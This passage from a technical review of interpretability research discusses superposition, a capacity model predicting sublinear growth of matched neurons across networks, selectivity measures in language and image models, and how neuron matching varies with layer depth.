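The idea that features compete for neurons comes from research on superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress five features of varying importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two opposite pairs. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

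Superposition works because sparse features are rarely active at the same time. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two features share a single number. Each feature is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and the network stores the difference $h = f_1 - f_2$. A positive $h$ means the first feature is active, and a negative $h$ means the second is. Errors occur only when both are active, because they cancel out. If $p$ is 1%, this rule recovers about 99% of each feature's variance, whereas a linear rule recovers only 50%, however rare the features are.

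Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat superposition as a problem of dividing a limited resource. They define a feature's capacity as the fraction of a dimension it occupies, from 0 to 1. The capacities of all features add up to at most the number of dimensions. In the best allocation, giving any feature with a partial share a little more capacity would reduce the loss by the same amount. The most important features get a full dimension, the least important get nothing, and those in between share dimensions if they are sparse enough.

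Capacity in this sense is a property of directions, not of individual neurons. In the wheel and fur example, both features have a full dimension after the rotation, yet neither has its own neuron. To explain match counts, Dravid and colleagues needed a measure that depends on single neurons.

### How well a neuron isolates a feature

Their measure is the isolation score. It starts by treating the activation of neuron $j$, with its mean subtracted, as a weighted sum of features:

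$$h_j = \sum_r W_{jr}\,z_r$$

Here $z_r$ is the activation of feature $r$, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and $W_{jr}$ is the strength of that feature in the neuron. If the features are uncorrelated, feature $r$ contributes $W_{jr}^2$ to the neuron's variance. The isolation score compares this contribution with everything else in the neuron:

$$s_r = \max_j \frac{W_{jr}^2}{\sigma_\infty^2 + \sum_{k\neq r} W_{jk}^2}$$

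The constant $\sigma_\infty^2$ is a fixed noise term for variation that the features do not explain. The score is thus the highest signal-to-interference ratio of any neuron.

Suppose a neuron has a variance of 8, of which 6 comes from a comma feature, 1.5 from other features and 0.5 from noise. The score for commas is 6/(1.5 + 0.5), or 3, and commas account for 75% of the variance. In general, a feature with score $s$ accounts for a fraction $s/(1+s)$ of its neuron's variance, which is more than half when $s$ is above 1. Two features can't both account for more than half of the same neuron's variance, so features with scores above 1 all have different neurons.

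The next step is to connect the score to matching. Take the best neurons for the same feature in two networks, with scores $s$ and $s'$. If everything else in the two neurons is unrelated, their correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+1/s)(1+1/s')}}$$

When the scores are equal, this simplifies to $s/(1+s)$, so scores of 1, 3 and 9 give correlations of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. Both neurons need a high score for a close match. If one scores 9 and the other scores 1, the correlation is only 0.67.

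Dravid and colleagues call a feature detectable if its score is at least a threshold $\tau > 1$, and they use the number of detectable features as an idealised match count. Their actual matching rule has no such threshold, but they argue that it has a similar effect, because a higher score means a higher correlation, which makes a neuron more likely to be its partner's nearest neighbour.

### Dividing up the budget

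The capacity model makes three assumptions about how a network with $N$ neurons isolates features.

The first is that a feature's importance, meaning how much it helps to reduce the loss, falls as a power law. Importance depends on how common and how predictive the feature is. If features are ranked from most to least important, the feature with rank $r$ has importance $w_r \propto r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta > 1$ so that the total importance is finite. With $\beta = 2$, the tenth feature is a hundredth as important as the first.

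Second, isolation has diminishing returns. Dividing a neuron's activation by $W_{jr}$ gives the feature plus interference with variance $1/s_r$. If the feature and the interference are both Gaussian, the variance that remains in the feature once the activation is known is $1/(1+s_r)$. The gain in predictive accuracy is proportional to $\log(1+s_r)$, so raising the score $s_r$ from 0 to 1 improves accuracy about seven times as much as raising it from 9 to 10.

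The third is a limited budget, meaning that the scores of all features can add up to at most $\kappa N$, where $\kappa$ is a constant. Dravid and colleagues derive this limit from the total variance of the activations. They assume this variance is at most proportional to $N$, since standard initialisation and normalisation keep activations at a similar scale. The noise sets a minimum for the score's denominator, so a high score requires a large variance.

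Together, these assumptions give the problem

$$\max_{s_r\ge 0}\ \sum_r w_r\log(1+s_r)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_r s_r\le\kappa N.$$

At the best allocation, a little more isolation must be equally valuable for every feature that has any. Otherwise, moving some of the budget from one feature to another would be an improvement. The value of a little more isolation for feature $r$ is $w_r/(1+s_r)$, so this ratio must be the same for all of them. This makes $1+s_r$ proportional to $r^{-\beta}$. If $r_0$ is the rank at which the score reaches zero, then

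$$s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1 \quad\text{for } r\le r_0,$$

and the score is zero for every feature beyond $r_0$.

The budget determines $r_0$. Treating rank as continuous, integrating the scores from rank 1 to $r_0$ and setting the total equal to the budget gives

$$\frac{r_0^\beta-\beta r_0}{\beta-1}+1 = \kappa N.$$

In a large network, the term $r_0^\beta$ dominates, so $r_0$ grows in proportion to $N^{1/\beta}$. The last detectable feature is the one with a score of exactly $\tau$, which has rank

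$$r_\tau = r_0\,(1+\tau)^{-1/\beta}.$$

This is a fixed fraction of $r_0$, so the match count also grows as $N^{1/\beta}$. Since $\beta$ is greater than 1, the exponent is less than 1.

With $\beta=2$, the budget equation simplifies to $r_0 = 1+\sqrt{\kappa N}$. The table applies it to two network sizes, with $\kappa=1$ and $\tau=3$. The values of $\kappa$ and $\tau$ are arbitrary, so only the changes between the columns are meaningful.

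| | 10,000 neurons | 1,000,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Features with any isolation ($r_0$) | 101 | 1,001 |
| Detectable features (matches) | 50 | 500 |
| Match share | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Score of the tenth feature | 101 | 10,019 |
| Mean score of detectable features | 197 | 1,997 |
| Median score of detectable features | 14 | 15 |
| Isolation of other features, per unmatched neuron | 0.005 | 0.0005 |

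The larger network has a hundred times as many neurons but only ten times as many matches.

### What the measured exponents imply

If the capacity model is correct, the measured exponents of about 0.5 to 0.7 imply a $\beta$ of about 2 to 1.4. Doubling a feature's rank would then divide its importance by about 4 to 2.7.

The match counts do not test this part of the model, because nobody has measured $\beta$ separately. Any exponent between 0 and 1 corresponds to some $\beta$ above 1, so the model would fit an exponent of 0.3 or 0.9 equally well. The model also does not explain why the exponents for language and image networks should be similar, which would require text and image features to lose importance at similar rates.

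The way loss falls with model size may be a poor independent measure of $\beta$ in large language models. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) studies a toy model in which, when superposition is weak, loss depends on how quickly feature frequency falls with rank. When superposition is strong, loss falls in inverse proportion to the model dimension, largely regardless of the frequencies. The paper places large language models in the strong regime.

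### Cleaner matches and a more mixed remainder

The model also predicts that as networks grow, matched neurons become cleaner while the rest become more mixed, which Dravid and colleagues call the Neuron Polarization Effect. The score of any one detectable feature grows roughly in proportion to $N$. The mean score of all detectable features grows more slowly, as $N^{(\beta-1)/\beta}$, because new features keep joining at the threshold. The isolation left for other features, divided by the number of unmatched neurons, falls as $N^{-(\beta-1)/\beta}$. These neurons have to represent a growing number of features that have no neuron of their own.

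The prediction about matched neurons is weaker than it sounds. In the table, the mean score rises tenfold while the median hardly changes. This follows from the formula for $s_r$, which depends only on a feature's rank relative to $r_0$. The share of detectable features with a score of at least $x$ is approximately

$$\left(\frac{1+\tau}{1+x}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

which does not involve $N$ at all. Each existing match becomes cleaner, but enough new ones join near the threshold to keep the distribution almost the same. Only the extreme scores at the top increase, and they pull up the mean.

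A test of the capacity model therefore needs to distinguish the mean from the typical neuron. If the share of matched neurons that respond to one coherent feature rises with model size, the capacity model needs a further assumption to explain the increase, such as a threshold that also rises.

### The simulation

Dravid and colleagues checked their derivation with artificial networks of $2^{10}$ to $2^{17}$ neurons (1,024 to 131,072) and six values of $\beta$ from 1.5 to 3. For each combination, they created four times as many features as neurons and solved the allocation problem. They generated activations for two networks in which each isolated feature had a neuron with the predicted score. Both networks received the same feature activations on 10,000 inputs, but each had its own noise and random mixture of background features.

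They matched the neurons with the same mutual-nearest-neighbour rule used for the real networks and averaged the results over ten runs. The match counts grew with exponents close to $1/\beta$. Mean isolation rose for matched neurons and fell for the others at about the predicted rates. When they varied the budget, the number of features per neuron and the number of inputs, the exponents stayed within about 0.05 of the prediction.

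In the simulation's artificial networks, the number of matches grew at the same rate as the number of isolated features. This supports a step in the argument that the algebra leaves open. The matching rule has no minimum correlation, so it could have returned many weak pairs that hid the trend.

The simulation can't show that real networks isolate features in this way, because the researchers built the predicted scores into the activations. Only about $N^{1/\beta}$ features have a neuron of their own before any matching, or about 360 in the largest network with $\beta=2$. The features were also independent of one another, and so were the two networks' background mixtures. Repeating the simulation with correlated features or partly shared mixtures would show how much the exponent depends on these choices.

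### What if isolation has an upper limit?

The slow growth depends on the assumption that a feature's isolation score can increase without limit. Summing the scores rank by rank, instead of using the integral, gives the most important feature more than a third of the budget when $\beta$ is 1.43 and about 60% when it is 2. The budget comes from activation variance, so a single neuron would have at least that share of the network's total variance, and its variance would have to grow in proportion as the network grew.

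Normalisation may keep the average variance per neuron roughly constant, as Dravid and colleagues assume. But if it also limits the variance of each individual neuron, the result changes completely. Suppose no score can exceed 99, which still allows two matched neurons to have a correlation of 0.99. With $\beta=2$, the features in the top tenth of the ranks up to $r_0$ reach this limit, and the budget for a large network becomes

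$$\kappa N \approx 9.9\,r_0 + 8.1\,r_0 = 18\,r_0.$$

The first term is the budget used by features at the limit, and the second is the budget used by the rest. Now $r_0$ and the match count both grow in proportion to $N$, so the match share would stay constant instead of falling. This holds for any fixed limit and any $\beta$ above 1.

In the earlier allocation model, Scherlis and colleagues allow each feature at most one dimension. If importance follows a power law and there are enough features, the number of features with a full dimension in their solution grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. Competition for limited capacity therefore doesn't explain the sublinear growth of matches by itself. A few top features must also take up most of the capacity at every model size.

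Researchers could check this in existing networks by testing whether the largest variances grow in proportion to the number of neurons. This would take little extra work, because the matching procedure already computes every neuron's standard deviation.

### Shared features and independent mixtures

The model also assumes that both networks have the same features in the same order of importance. This is a reasonable approximation for two language models trained on similar text. The assumption less clearly holds for the image comparisons, where one network generates pictures and the other may learn to connect them with captions. A detail of texture might be very important for generating a picture but have little use in connecting it with a caption.

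The growth of matches could slow simply because rarer features isolated in one network are less likely to be isolated in the other. Suppose isolation does have an upper limit, so the number of isolated features grows in proportion to $N$. Suppose also that the chance of finding the feature with rank $r$ isolated in the other network falls as $r^{-0.4}$. The match count then grows as $N^{0.6}$, in the middle of the measured range, whatever the value of $\beta$. We therefore can't use the count to distinguish this explanation from the one Dravid and colleagues propose.

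The assumption that features are uncorrelated is certainly not exactly true. Fur and dogs, for example, often appear together. If their features have a correlation of 0.8, a clean fur neuron in one network and a clean dog neuron in another also have a correlation of 0.8, whereas the model predicts zero. Correlated features can also affect what a network learns. Shi and colleagues describe toy models in which such features help to reconstruct one another, so training groups them in clusters instead of separating them.

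This also weakens the assumption that each network mixes its less important features independently. Scherlis and colleagues note that Elhage and colleagues found features of similar importance more likely to share dimensions. Both importance and correlation come partly from the training data, so two networks might mix some of the same features. Their neurons could then match without isolating individual features. The toy networks of Longon and colleagues suggest this is uncommon, since their neurons almost never had a counterpart with a similar mixture in another network. But toy networks may lack the correlations that would make mixtures recur in real ones.

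### Why a network would isolate features at all

The capacity model rewards a network only for making a feature readable from one neuron. In real networks, the next layer can combine many neurons, as in the wheel and fur example. Elhage and colleagues argue that the nonlinear function encourages features to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee it.

The logarithmic formula may also overstate the benefit of isolation when features are sparse. In the example with two features sharing one number, each has an isolation score of 1, so half of its variance is unexplained under the Gaussian formula. But when each feature is active 1% of the time, the simple nonlinear rule leaves only about 1% of the variance unexplained, so isolating either feature further would gain very little.

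Mixed neurons can form even when a network has enough capacity. Shi and colleagues review work by Lecomte and others on networks with at least as many neurons as features. Random starting weights sometimes caused several features to share a neuron, and regularisation or noise in training then kept them together.

The model describes the best allocation but does not show that training reaches it. Dravid and colleagues call studying this an important next step. Such work might also help explain why DINOv3's match counts followed no clear power law, since the model includes the training objective only through the importance of features.

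*Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) offers one possible mechanism based on training. In a small network, updates from common tasks undo what it has just learned about a rare task before that task appears again. A larger network retains more of each update and can build on it. The researchers tested the effect of delay by adding examples of a comparison task to the training data, either a few at a time or in larger, less frequent groups. With the same total number of examples, the network learned the task less well when the gaps were longer. This mechanism could explain why larger networks acquire rarer features without assuming that they divide a budget optimally. It doesn't predict how many of those features would get their own neurons, so it gives no exponent to compare with the match counts.

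## What matched neurons respond to in larger models

The capacity model predicts that as networks grow, matched neurons mix fewer features and other neurons mix more. Dravid and colleagues looked for this pattern in real models by measuring selectivity, or how narrow a set of things a neuron responds to or affects. Nobody can observe a network's features directly, so they used one indirect measure for language models and another for image models. The number of features a neuron detects also depends on how features are defined. For example, a neuron that responds to cats and dogs detects one feature if the feature is "mammal" and two if each species is a feature. Dravid and colleagues therefore use their results to compare groups of neurons, not to judge individual ones.

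### Selectivity in language models

The language measure concerns a neuron's effect on the model's predictions. Each token $v$ has a vector $u_v$ in the unembedding matrix, and the cosine similarity between this vector and the neuron's output weights,

$$s_v = \cos(w_{\text{out}}, u_v),$$

is high if the neuron directly promotes the token. The measure is the excess kurtosis of these similarities over a vocabulary of $V$ tokens:

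$$\frac{\frac{1}{V}\sum_v (s_v-\bar s)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{V}\sum_v (s_v-\bar s)^2\right)^2}-3$$

Subtracting 3 gives a Gaussian distribution a score of 0. A neuron that strongly affects a few tokens and hardly affects the others scores far above 0, as the prediction and suppression neurons in GPT-2 do.

In Pythia, the mean score of the neurons that matched OPT rose with model size, while the mean for unmatched neurons fell slightly and stayed near zero. In OPT and Qwen2.5, the mean also rose for matched neurons and was close to zero for the others.

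*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) provides some independent support for using kurtosis this way. It compared neurons already known to promote one concept with random neurons from the same layers. The median concept neuron had higher kurtosis than 90% of the random ones in Llama-2-7B and 95% in OLMo-7B. But those concept neurons were known for coherent effects on the vocabulary, so the test doesn't cover neurons that detect one feature and act through later layers. In another model, Avrahamy and colleagues found high kurtosis mainly in the middle and final layers. The average kurtosis of matched neurons can therefore change with their depth, and Dravid and colleagues did not adjust for this.

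The mean is also a poor measure of the typical neuron's excess kurtosis, because a single neuron with a value of 1,000 raises the mean of 1,000 neurons by 1. The median would have been a better test of the capacity model.

A more basic problem is that the score depends on the model's width. When vectors have $d$ coordinates, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, so the background similarities shrink as the model widens. Suppose a neuron promotes 20 tokens equally and those tokens' vectors are at right angles to one another. Its cosine with each is $1/\sqrt{20}$, or 0.22, at any width. If the other token vectors in a vocabulary of 50,000 point in random directions, the neuron's excess kurtosis is about 0.5 at the width of Pythia-160M (768 coordinates) and about 21 at the width of Pythia-12B (5,120 coordinates), even though it promotes 20 tokens in both.

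Real token vectors are not random, so it is unclear how much of the measured rise comes from width. The low scores of unmatched neurons don't settle this, because a neuron with no favoured tokens scores about zero at any width. One way to correct for width would be to convert each score into the number of equally promoted tokens that would produce it at that width. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026), the effect of steering a model towards a concept similarly seemed to grow with model size in raw units, but the paper attributes the growth to the measurement.

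### A language model as judge of image neurons

Image models have no vocabulary, so Dravid and colleagues used GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that can interpret pictures, to judge the models' neurons. For each neuron, they ranked the 50,000 generated images by its average activation across the image. They then showed GPT-5.4 the top 20, with heatmaps of where the neuron was active, and asked whether a single visual feature explained them all. The instructions allowed textures and patterns that are hard to name, as well as objects.

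At each model size, GPT-5.4 judged five separate sets of 100 matched neurons and five of 100 unmatched ones. In OpenCLIP, the share judged to have a single feature rose with model size for matched neurons and fell for unmatched neurons. DINOv2 and the diffusion models showed the same pattern, but these two results are not independent because the matched neurons came from the same pairs. Showing GPT-5.4 more images made it less likely to find a single feature, but the gap between matched and unmatched neurons stayed stable from 2 images to 50.

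The width problem doesn't affect this result, which is a share of neurons rather than a mean. The capacity model predicts little change in the typical matched neuron, so it needs an additional assumption if the rising share is real.

Dravid and colleagues checked the judge, GPT-5.4, by testing whether it could predict a neuron's activations. They showed it the top 20 images for a random neuron in the smallest OpenCLIP model, then ten new images without heatmaps. Five were the neuron's next most activating images, and five came at random from the bottom half of the ranking. Over five sets of 100 neurons, GPT-5.4 classified 79% of the images correctly, compared with 50% expected by chance. It found 70% of the activating images, and 87% of the images it picked were activating.

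GPT-5.4's predictions therefore reflect real properties of these neurons, but the test doesn't check whether it correctly judges which neurons have a single feature. Human judges could check this by labeling a sample of neurons, or researchers could test whether predictions are more accurate for the neurons that GPT-5.4 calls single-feature. The test also covers only one model size, so it can't detect whether GPT-5.4 judges the features of larger models more leniently.

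The test images were also easy, since the activating ones ranked 21st to 25th out of 50,000. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) gave people a similar task, in which participants saw examples and then picked the more activating of two images. Participants were right about 80% of the time when the images came from the extremes of a neuron's range, but their accuracy fell sharply when the strongly activating images came from the 99th percentile instead of the very top.

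A neuron whose top 20 images seem to show one feature may therefore still respond less strongly to other features. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider and Rizwan, 2025) found that even the language-model neurons most strongly associated with a concept responded to several concepts, often in different ranges of activation. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) also found additional meanings in language-model neurons by repeatedly revising each neuron's explanation instead of producing it in one pass. If GPT-5.4 misses secondary features equally often in matched and unmatched neurons, the absolute shares are too high but the trends may still be right.

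Zimmermann and colleagues compared nine image models and found that units in larger models were no easier to interpret. This doesn't contradict the result for matched neurons, because the study sampled units at random and its largest model had 89 million parameters, about as many as the smallest models Dravid and colleagues studied.

### More matched neurons for code and mathematics

Dravid and colleagues next examined what kinds of text activate matched neurons. For each neuron in Pythia that matched OPT, they took the 20 most activating contexts in the Pile's validation set and recorded the source of each. They grouped the Pile's 22 sources into five categories:

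| Category | Main sources | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Code | GitHub | 11.95% |
| Mathematics | DM Mathematics | 3.17% |
| Formal and scientific | ArXiv, PubMed, legal texts, patents, StackExchange | 46.44% |
| General prose | Web pages, books, Wikipedia | 34.30% |
| Conversational | Subtitles, chat logs, emails | 4.15% |

A raw count would favour the largest categories, so they divided each category's share of the top contexts by its share of all tokens:

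$$\text{normalised share} = \frac{\text{share of top contexts}}{\text{share of tokens}}$$

If 1,000 neurons have 20,000 top contexts and 4,780 of them are code, code's share is 23.9%. Dividing this by 11.95%, code's share of the text, gives 2, so code is twice as common in the top contexts as in the text.

The normalised shares of code and mathematics rose with model size, while those of general prose and conversation fell. The fall is partly a result of the normalisation, because the five normalised shares, weighted by their token shares, must average 1. If code goes from 1 to 2, the other categories must fall to an average of 0.86. Because the total number of matches grows with model size, the number of matched neurons for prose can still rise, though more slowly than the number for code.

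Every size of Pythia had the same training data, so seeing more code can't explain why the larger models have more code neurons. They must be representing the same data differently, for instance by giving rarer features their own neurons. But the matches also depend on OPT, so the shift in what matched neurons respond to could partly reflect which neurons the larger OPT models have available to match.

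As a control, Dravid and colleagues ran the same calculation three times at each model size on 1,000 random unmatched neurons. These neurons favoured some categories, but their preferences stayed fairly stable as the models grew. Qwen2.5 showed the same contrast between matched and unmatched neurons. The shift is therefore not a general property of neurons in larger models.

The categories are rough because they are based on where a text came from, not on what the neuron detects in it. The mathematics category contains only one collection of computer-generated exercises, while ArXiv research papers count as formal text. A neuron that responds to digits or to the wording of an exercise could raise the mathematics share without detecting anything mathematical. The averages also don't show how specialized each neuron is. Code's 23.9% share of top contexts could mean that every neuron has about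 five code contexts among its top 20, or that about a quarter of neurons have only code contexts and the rest have none.

Evidence on a different kind of neuron shows no clear link between model size and specialization. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) examined neurons that help predict when a language model will state something false. It measured how much worse they predicted this outside the subject area where they were identified. Performance fell by 0.201 in a model with 3 billion parameters, 0.294 in one with 3.8 billion and 0.160 in one with 8 billion. These models came from different families and covered a narrow range of sizes, so they are a much weaker test of the effect of size than Pythia.

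### The JavaScript filter

Dravid and colleagues tested how specialized a matched neuron can be by using one to pick out JavaScript from other code. They started with Pythia-6.9B neurons whose top contexts in the Pile had been labelled as JavaScript-related by a language model. Among the matched ones, they chose the neuron with the highest normalised activation on its top 20 contexts. They chose an unmatched neuron from the same layer by the same rule, then tested both on CodeSearchNet, a collection of functions in six programming languages.

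JavaScript makes up about 6% of the tokens in CodeSearchNet's training set, or roughly 16 million. For each neuron, the researchers ranked all the functions by the neuron's average activation and kept the highest-ranked ones until they had 16 million tokens. They then further trained the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 on each selection and tested it on new JavaScript functions. For comparison, they did the same with a random selection and with the true JavaScript functions.

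| Training data | F1 | Perplexity on JavaScript |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 6.73 |
| Random selection | 0.06 | 3.59 |
| Unmatched neuron | 0.09 | 3.23 |
| Matched neuron | 0.98 | 3.02 |
| True labels | 1.00 | 3.01 |

F1 combines the fraction of selected functions that are JavaScript with the fraction of JavaScript functions selected. Every selection is as large as the JavaScript set, so the two fractions and F1 are all nearly equal. Perplexity measures prediction error. A perplexity of 3 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens.

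The matched neuron found almost all the JavaScript, and training on its selection worked as well as training on the true labels, within the margin of error. The unmatched neuron's F1 was barely above random selection's, yet training on its selection closed about 60% of the perplexity gap between random selection and true labels. It often selected PHP, another web language, which presumably helped the model learn JavaScript. The neurons differed much more in how well they identified JavaScript than in how useful their selections were for training.

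This experiment shows that a matched neuron can separate one programming language from five others almost perfectly. The test is fair to that neuron because the researchers chose it using the Pile and tested it on different data. But they tested only one matched and one unmatched neuron, and chose neither at random. The matched neuron might be exceptional, or the labelling model might have mistaken the unmatched one for a JavaScript neuron because web pages often mix languages. The experiment also used only one model size, so it doesn't show that specialization grows with size. Testing every JavaScript-labelled neuron, matched and unmatched, in each Pythia model would address these problems.

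### Are selective neurons simply easier to match?

Matched neurons may be more selective partly because the matching rule favours selective neurons. Pearson correlation gives most weight to positions where activations are far from their mean. Two neurons with rare, strong activations on the same few thousand tokens can therefore correlate highly even if their activations differ on the other ten million. Few other neurons are active on exactly those tokens, so each neuron is also likely to be the other's nearest neighbour. A neuron with moderate activations on many tokens has more candidates for nearest neighbour. This would fit Gurnee and colleagues' finding that universal neurons in GPT-2 activate rarely but strongly.

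Dravid and colleagues accept part of this point. They describe their rule as a filter that tends to keep well-isolated features, and their capacity model depends on this tendency. So a selectivity gap between matched and unmatched neurons at any one model size is unsurprising. The claim that the gap widens as models grow is more interesting, but the filter could contribute to that too.

The share of neurons that match falls as models grow, which could raise the average selectivity of matched neurons even if neurons overall became no more selective. Suppose selectivity followed the same bell curve in every model, and only the most selective neurons matched. If the match share fell from 10% to 2%, the mean selectivity of matched neurons would rise from 1.75 to 2.42 standard deviations above the overall average. The mean for unmatched neurons would also rise, from −0.19 to −0.05, because some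 fairly selective neurons would no longer match. Dravid and colleagues found that unmatched neurons became less selective instead, so the smaller match share alone can't explain all their results.

A filter could still explain them if neurons in general become less selective as models grow, and there is independent evidence that they do. In *Learning Towards Emergence*, Wang, Di and colleagues (2025) tested 1,000 random neurons in each of six Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They ran the models on texts labelled by natural language, source or programming language. For each neuron, they found the label with the most unusual activations and measured how much these differed from the neuron's activations on all the texts. The difference shrank as model size increased for all three sets of labels.

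Matched neurons make up a smaller share of larger models, so a random sample increasingly reflects the unmatched ones. The result supports the trend in unmatched neurons but not the one in matched neurons. It may also overstate the decline, because a neuron that responds to something narrower than the labels, such as software licences, would not stand out much on any label.

The rule researchers use to select neurons can strongly affect which kinds they find. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* ranked neurons by the linear correlation between their activation and a number's size, and found only neurons whose activation steadily rose or fell as the number grew. The ranking missed neurons that were most active for numbers in the middle of the range, which all 17 models in the study also had.

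Matching neurons by correlation may bias some of these measures more than others. Matching doesn't use output weights, so its link to vocabulary kurtosis is indirect. The image judgements and document categories are more open to bias because they depend on a neuron's strongest activations, which also have the most influence on the correlations used to match it.

Several controls could separate the effect of the matching rule from a real change in the neurons:

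- Compare each matched neuron with an unmatched one from the same layer that is active equally often and has similar skew and kurtosis in its activations. The random unmatched neurons in the main comparisons do not control for this.
- Compare the same share of neurons at every size, such as the 1% with the highest correlations, so that a falling match share can't make the group more exclusive.
- Measure selectivity in all neurons before matching, and check whether the most selective 1% become more selective as models grow.

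It would take little extra work to check whether the neurons matched by accident in the shuffled-input test are also unusually selective. If they are, the matching rule favours selective neurons even when the two networks have nothing in common to match.

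## Whether late layers are more task-specific

Researchers often describe early layers as learning general features, such as edges, and late layers as learning features specific to the training task. On this view, matched neurons should become scarcer towards the output. The view combines three claims, each of which could be true without the others:

- Fewer neurons match in late layers than in early ones.
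- A neuron's partner in another network is at a similar relative depth, which is its layer's position as a fraction of the network's total depth.
- Late layers serve the training task instead of representing general features.

A layer can be task-specific and still have neurons that match across networks. In the output layer of an image classifier, each unit gives the score for one class, such as "tabby cat", so no layer is more task-specific. Yet if two accurate classifiers learned the same classes, every output unit in one should have a close match in the other.

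### Matched neurons by depth in Pythia and OpenCLIP

Dravid and colleagues examined how deep matched neurons are in models of different sizes, using Pythia's matches with OPT and OpenCLIP's matches with diffusion models. They numbered a model's $L$ layers from 0 and gave layer $\ell$ a relative depth of $\ell/(L-1)$. They divided the range from 0 to 1 into 12 equal bins and calculated the fraction of the model's matched neurons in each.

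Every model had matched neurons in several bins, but not in equal numbers. Some models, including Pythia-6.9B and OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 (about 300 million parameters), had more of them in early layers. No single pattern held across all sizes and both kinds of model. Dravid and colleagues present the analysis mainly as a check that the growth in matches doesn't come from one part of the network.

Small differences between bins mean little, because the bins don't always contain the same number of layers. Pythia-6.9B has 32 layers, so eight bins contain three layers and four contain two. A three-layer bin would have 50% more matches than a two-layer bin even if every layer had the same number of matches. The uneven bins can't explain the early concentration in that model, though, since the first three bins and the last three contain eight layers each.

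The image results also bear on task-specificity, because the two networks in each pair learned different tasks. If OpenCLIP's late neurons were useful only for connecting pictures with captions, few would have a counterpart in a diffusion model, and matches would become rarer towards the output at every model size. This happens in ViT-L/14, but not at every size in the family.

Even a consistent drop in matching at late layers would have been ambiguous, because late neurons might match just as poorly between two OpenCLIP models that differ only in their random seed. The drop would be evidence of task-specificity only if it were larger than the drop between two such models, and Dravid and colleagues had no such pairs for comparison.

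The lack of a consistent drop doesn't show that late layers are general, either. The matching procedure searches every layer, so a late OpenCLIP neuron that detects dogs could match a neuron halfway through the diffusion model. The Pythia results aren't evidence about task-specificity, because Pythia and OPT both learned to predict the next token.

### Agreement between image networks with different seeds

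*Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla, 2025) gives clearer evidence of a decline with depth. They trained pairs of convolutional networks from different random starts, using two ResNet and two VGG designs. They trained some pairs on ImageNet and others on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. They recorded each channel's activation at the centre of the image, but using a random position instead gave the same trends.

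In each layer, one network's neurons were mapped onto a second network's in three ways. The strictest mapping paired the neurons one-to-one, the next allowed any rotation or reflection (Procrustes), and the loosest allowed any weighted sums (linear regression). The score was the correlation between the mapped activations and the second network's actual activations.

All three scores were highest in the earliest layers and fell with depth. The table gives the one-to-one scores for the ImageNet networks, before and after a random rotation of one network's axes.

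| Network | Lowest and highest layer | Lowest and highest layer after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.202, 0.721 | 0.154, 0.581 |
| ResNet50 | 0.225, 0.791 | 0.143, 0.739 |
| VGG16 | 0.288, 0.746 | 0.181, 0.599 |
| VGG19 | 0.292, 0.799 | 0.171, 0.562 |

The rotation lowered the score in almost every layer, and in one ResNet18 layer the original score was three times the rotated one. Individual neurons therefore agree more than they would if the layers only encoded the same information. A fall in the score from above 0.7 to below 0.3 almost certainly means that fewer pairs of neurons are closely correlated, although the score doesn't directly measure the share of neurons that match. This extends the decline found in the 2015 AlexNets to newer designs.

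The decline doesn't show that late layers are task-specific, because both networks in each pair had the same task. It could also come from small differences in early layers that accumulate, since each layer processes the previous layer's output. Nor does the decline depend on class labels, since Kapoor and colleagues also found it in two ResNet50 networks trained with Momentum Contrast, a method that learns from pictures without labels.

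Some of the agreement between early layers may not come from learning. Under the Procrustes mapping, the earliest layers already agreed closely before training, and training changed their agreement little or, in some cases, lowered it. Kapoor and colleagues attribute this to early layers being nearly linear functions of the input image, even with random weights. This result concerns whole layers, not individual neurons.

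Kapoor and colleagues also tested the ImageNet networks on 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches, silhouettes and objects with the wrong texture. Early layers matched across networks about as well as they did on ordinary photographs, while late layers matched less well. They suggest that late layers contain task-specific features that are sensitive to these changes, but differences that accumulate from layer to layer could have the same effect.

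Agreement also declined with depth between ViT-B/16 vision transformers. But rotating the axes didn't significantly change the one-to-one score, so there was no sign that individual coordinates corresponded. The comparison used the vector of the class token, an extra token that gathers information from the whole picture, rather than the MLP neurons. It therefore doesn't conflict with the many matched MLP neurons that Dravid and colleagues found in vision transformers, or show how the number of matched neurons changes with depth.

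### Partners at similar depth

Gurnee and colleagues found that a GPT-2 neuron's closest match in another network tends to be at a similar depth. Studies that compare whole layers find the same pattern in image networks.

Kornblith and colleagues used it to test measures of similarity. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. For each layer in one copy, a good measure should give the highest score to the same layer in another copy. Their own measure, linear CKA, is

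$$\operatorname{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $X$ and $Y$ contain the two layers' centred activations, with a column for each neuron. The numerator compares every neuron in one layer with every neuron in the other and adds up the squares. In the wheel and fur example, the four correlations of 0.71 or −0.71 have squares that add up to 2. The denominator is also 2, so CKA is 1 even though no neuron has an exact counterpart.

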